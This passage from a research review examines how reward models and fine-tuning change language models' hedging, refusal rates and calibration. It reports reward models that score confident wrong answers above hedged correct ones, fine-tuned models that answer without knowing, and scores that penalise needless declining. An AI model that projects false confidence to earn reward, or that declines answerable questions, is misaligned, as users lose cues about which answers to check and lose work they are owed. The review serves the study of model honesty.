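The raters therefore showed only a slight dislike of doubt, while the reward model penalized it heavily. If the model's scores work like those of InstructGPT's reward model, a gap of 5.89 points means predicted odds of about 360 to 1 that a rater would prefer the plain opening. The model may have exaggerated a small bias in its training data, although it was scoring fragments quite unlike the full texts that raters compared. Answers that begin "I'm not sure" may also well be worse answers, and counting phrases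 cannot separate raters' dislike of doubt from their dislike of worse answers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *One Bias After Another*, keeping the answer the same and changing only the wording. They tested five public reward models, four of them recent and highly ranked, on questions with known answers from four benchmarks, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last.

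Every column except the last shows results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The last column covers all four benchmarks and shows how many percentage points less often the reward model prefers the correct answer when that answer is hedged.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged correct to plain wrong | Prefers hedged wrong to plain wrong | Average drop from hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 46.0% | 37.6% | 9.4 |
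| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.9% | 2.9% | 30.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 55.6% | 6.1% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 56.8% | 28.3% | 22.6 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 46.3% | 2.4% | 27.1 |

The average drop across the five was 22.6 points. Skywork's Llama model led a public ranking of reward models at the time, yet it scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. On school maths questions, it scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time. A language model trained with it would usually get more reward for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged correct one. People also miss more errors in confident answers, so this training could make the remaining errors harder to find.

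The bias seems fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from plain answers, and removed it. The average drop then shrank to 1.8 points or less in every model, and in two of them hedging helped a little. Accuracy on a general test of reward models did not fall significantly. Developers may have similarly corrected their own reward models, which are not public.

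Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. They used exam questions, and most prompts included a request to express certainty or doubt. Answers from the base model and the SFT version expressed doubt more often than certainty, while those from the RLHF version, text-davinci-003, expressed certainty more often. They found a similar reversal between Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning.

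This looks like the opposite of what Ouyang and colleagues saw in InstructGPT, but the two findings can be compatible. The pumpkin answer hedges by listing many possibilities, not by using words like "I'm not sure". The questions also differed, and a multiple-choice exam question gives a model less room to answer that it depends on the circumstances. One weakness of the comparison is that the SFT version was also trained on highly rated samples from other models, so raters had some influence on it too.

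When these hedges are lost, readers lose some indication of which answers to check. Across nine models, answers that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt.

The same researchers tested whether this helps users. In a game, participants saw an AI agent's answers to hard questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on each one. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look it up scored zero. Each version of the game had 25 participants and 50 questions.

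| How the agent expressed confidence | Good decisions in the unreliable rounds | Good decisions in the reliable rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confident when right, doubtful when wrong | no such rounds | 97% |
| Confident about five wrong answers early on | 76% | 86% |
| Doubtful about five correct answers early on | 66% | 98% |

The agent's unnecessary doubt hurt participants more at first than its confident errors did, but they recovered completely once the agent became reliable. They never fully recovered after a few confident errors. With so few participants the exact figures are uncertain, but hedging too much appears to do less lasting damage than hedging too little. In a separate version without feedback, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. A model that drops its hedges therefore sounds certain to its users, even if its answers never express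 certainty explicitly.

### Fine-tuned models that decline less often

If fine-tuning lowered error rates only by making models cautious, fine-tuned models should decline more questions than their base models. Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found the reverse. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task:

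- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- solving anagrams
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another
- answering science questions
- transforming information, such as reordering a timetable

The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. They wrote rules for a program that classified each answer as correct, wrong or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and any output that was not an answer.

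Fine-tuned models gave more correct answers than base models and also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. In the GPT family, avoidance fell from the smallest GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, rose slightly with GPT-3.5 and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family. Models did not reliably avoid harder questions more often, so users could not count on a model to either be right or decline at any level of difficulty.

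However, the researchers counted text that could not be read as an answer as avoidance, and the base models tended to produce such text, so most of the avoidance lost after fine-tuning was not caution. Some of the avoidance that remained did take the form of admitting ignorance, which the researchers welcomed, but this pattern was inconsistent and too weak to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

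This also helps to explain why Lexin Zhou's study seems to contradict InstructGPT's results. When GPT-3 ignored a request and continued the article instead, OpenAI's raters could mark the additions as made up. Zhou's study counts a failure to answer as avoidance, so similar behaviour can make a base model look worse in InstructGPT's results and better in Zhou's.

A model can give more wrong answers without becoming less accurate on the questions it answers. The figures below are invented but follow the study's pattern.

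| | Correct | Avoided | Wrong | Error rate when answering | Wrong, as a share of everything not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 38% |
| Fine-tuned model | 45 | 5 | 50 | 53% | 91% |

The fine-tuned model gives more wrong answers, but a larger share of its answers are right. The researchers used the last column to measure the tendency to answer without knowing. On that measure, o4-mini scored 99% on SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 33%, so making models more capable does not inevitably produce this tendency.

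The study provides less evidence about RLHF in particular. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of size, the researchers compared nine pairs of models, with identical pretraining within each pair. Six of the pairs were BLOOM models, whose fine-tuning used a mixture of tasks and no human preferences. Only the three Llama 2 pairs included RLHF, and they also included SFT. Avoidance generally fell after fine-tuning, which suggests that learning to follow instructions may be enough to cause the drop.

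In a separate document, Lexin Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar behaviour in models too recent for the study, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the examples anecdotal, and the models are now several generations old.

### Calibration before and after training

A confidence threshold is only useful if a model's confidence tracks how often it is right. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, but its calibration got worse after post-training. Lexin Zhou and colleagues cite the report as an example of "RLHF ruining calibration", although the post-training may have included steps other than RLHF.

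Even with a sensible penalty for errors, a poorly calibrated model can answer when it should abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an error loses three, and abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer only when it is at least 75% confident. If fine-tuning has inflated its confidence, so that it is right only 60% of the time when it is 80% confident, it will answer those questions and lose an average of 0.6 points on each (0.6 − 0.4 × 3).

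But a model with worse calibration may still be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. If so, a developer can fix the problem by raising the threshold, in this example to the reported confidence at which the model is right 75% of the time. The problem is permanent only if, after training, the model's confidence no longer separates correct answers from wrong ones. GPT-4's calibration result also concerns the probabilities of the answer letters, while a chatbot user sees only words.

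### Scores for declining the right questions

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, proposed scores that compare each answer before and after training. A prudence score measures how often the trained model declines questions it cannot answer:

prudence = declined after training ÷ all questions not answered correctly either before or after training

(The numerator counts only questions from the group in the denominator.) An over-conservativeness score measures how many good answers were lost:

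over-conservativeness = correct before but declined after ÷ all correct before

The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. The table applies these definitions to a hypothetical model that, before training, answers all 100 questions and gets 40 right.

| What training does | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines 30 it got wrong and 10 it got right | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |
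| Declines half of all questions at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Declines everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Learns 30 more answers and declines nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Declining indiscriminately does not raise a model's honesty score, which is the score's main advantage over a plain error rate. But a model that learns 30 new answers scores no better than one that declines everything. Yang and colleagues deliberately left gains in knowledge out of the score and measured accuracy alongside it, so a developer would need to report both measures.

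The scores treat a question as unknown to a model if the model fails to answer it correctly, but a model can fail even when it has the relevant knowledge. Hu and colleagues asked models everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. These models presumably know what a car wash is for. The prudence score would reward them for declining to answer, although it would be better if they used what they know.

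Yang and colleagues also trained models to decline more selectively. In their simplest method, the model answers each training question ten times. If enough of the answers are correct, one of the correct ones becomes the demonstration. Otherwise, the demonstration is an apology for being unable to answer. This is SFT, but it avoids the problem John Schulman described because the demonstrations depend on what the model can already answer. The cut-off works like the threshold *c*/(1 + *c*), so a developer who thinks an error is three times as bad as a correct answer is good could require eight correct answers out of ten.

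They used this and similar methods to train Llama 2 chat models on 8,000 trivia questions, and reported that the models became markedly more honest with little loss of helpfulness. Meta had already trained those models with RLHF, but the models evidently still had much to learn about when to decline to answer.

### Comparing models at the same caution and the same length

Researchers can also separate caution from accuracy by having both models answer the same share of questions. They can record each model's confidence in every answer, keep the most confident half from each model, and compare the error rates. The confidence scores only have to rank the answers usefully, so this works even for poorly calibrated models.

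If o4-mini answered only 48% of the SimpleQA questions, its error rate on them would be 50% if it chose perfectly which ones to answer and 76% if it chose at random. The newer model's error rate was 54%. If choosing by o4-mini's own confidence ratings also lowered its error rate to about 54%, the newer model's advantage would come entirely from its willingness to decline. If that lowered it only to 65%, the newer model would have to know more or be better at judging its own answers.

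Length needs a similar comparison, because reward models can change how much a model writes. Fein and colleagues had a model rewrite correct solutions to maths problems, increasing their average length from 171 words to 477, and compared both versions with wrong solutions of about 184 words. The older OpenAssistant reward model preferred the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was short and 83.7% when it was long. For AllenAI's newer reward model, the rate fell from 81.2% with short correct solutions to 56.2% with long ones. Its developers had tried to stop it from favouring long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

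A developer who switched from the first kind of reward model to the second might get a model that writes much less. Fewer of its responses would then contain an error, even if each claim were no more reliable. Shorter answers may account for up to two-fifths of the drop in gpt-5-main's wrong claims per response.

To test whether RLHF reduces errors or only shortens answers, researchers can ask the models from before and after RLHF for the same number of facts about each subject and have people check them. Evans and colleagues used a cruder version on TruthfulQA, grading long answers only up to a fixed cut-off. This limits the advantage of short answers but hides any errors after the cut-off.

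Fixing the length also has a drawback, because it stops a model from leaving out low-confidence claims, which is one of the more useful things training can teach it. The best design would therefore test each model twice, once with a fixed number of facts and once with no set length, and count both correct and wrong claims each time. If the trained model makes fewer errors only when the length isn't fixed, the count of correct claims shows how much useful detail it left out. Among the human-checked experiments, the one on BBC articles came closest to this design, because its raters judged both whether the article supported the shorter summaries and whether the summaries still covered the important information.
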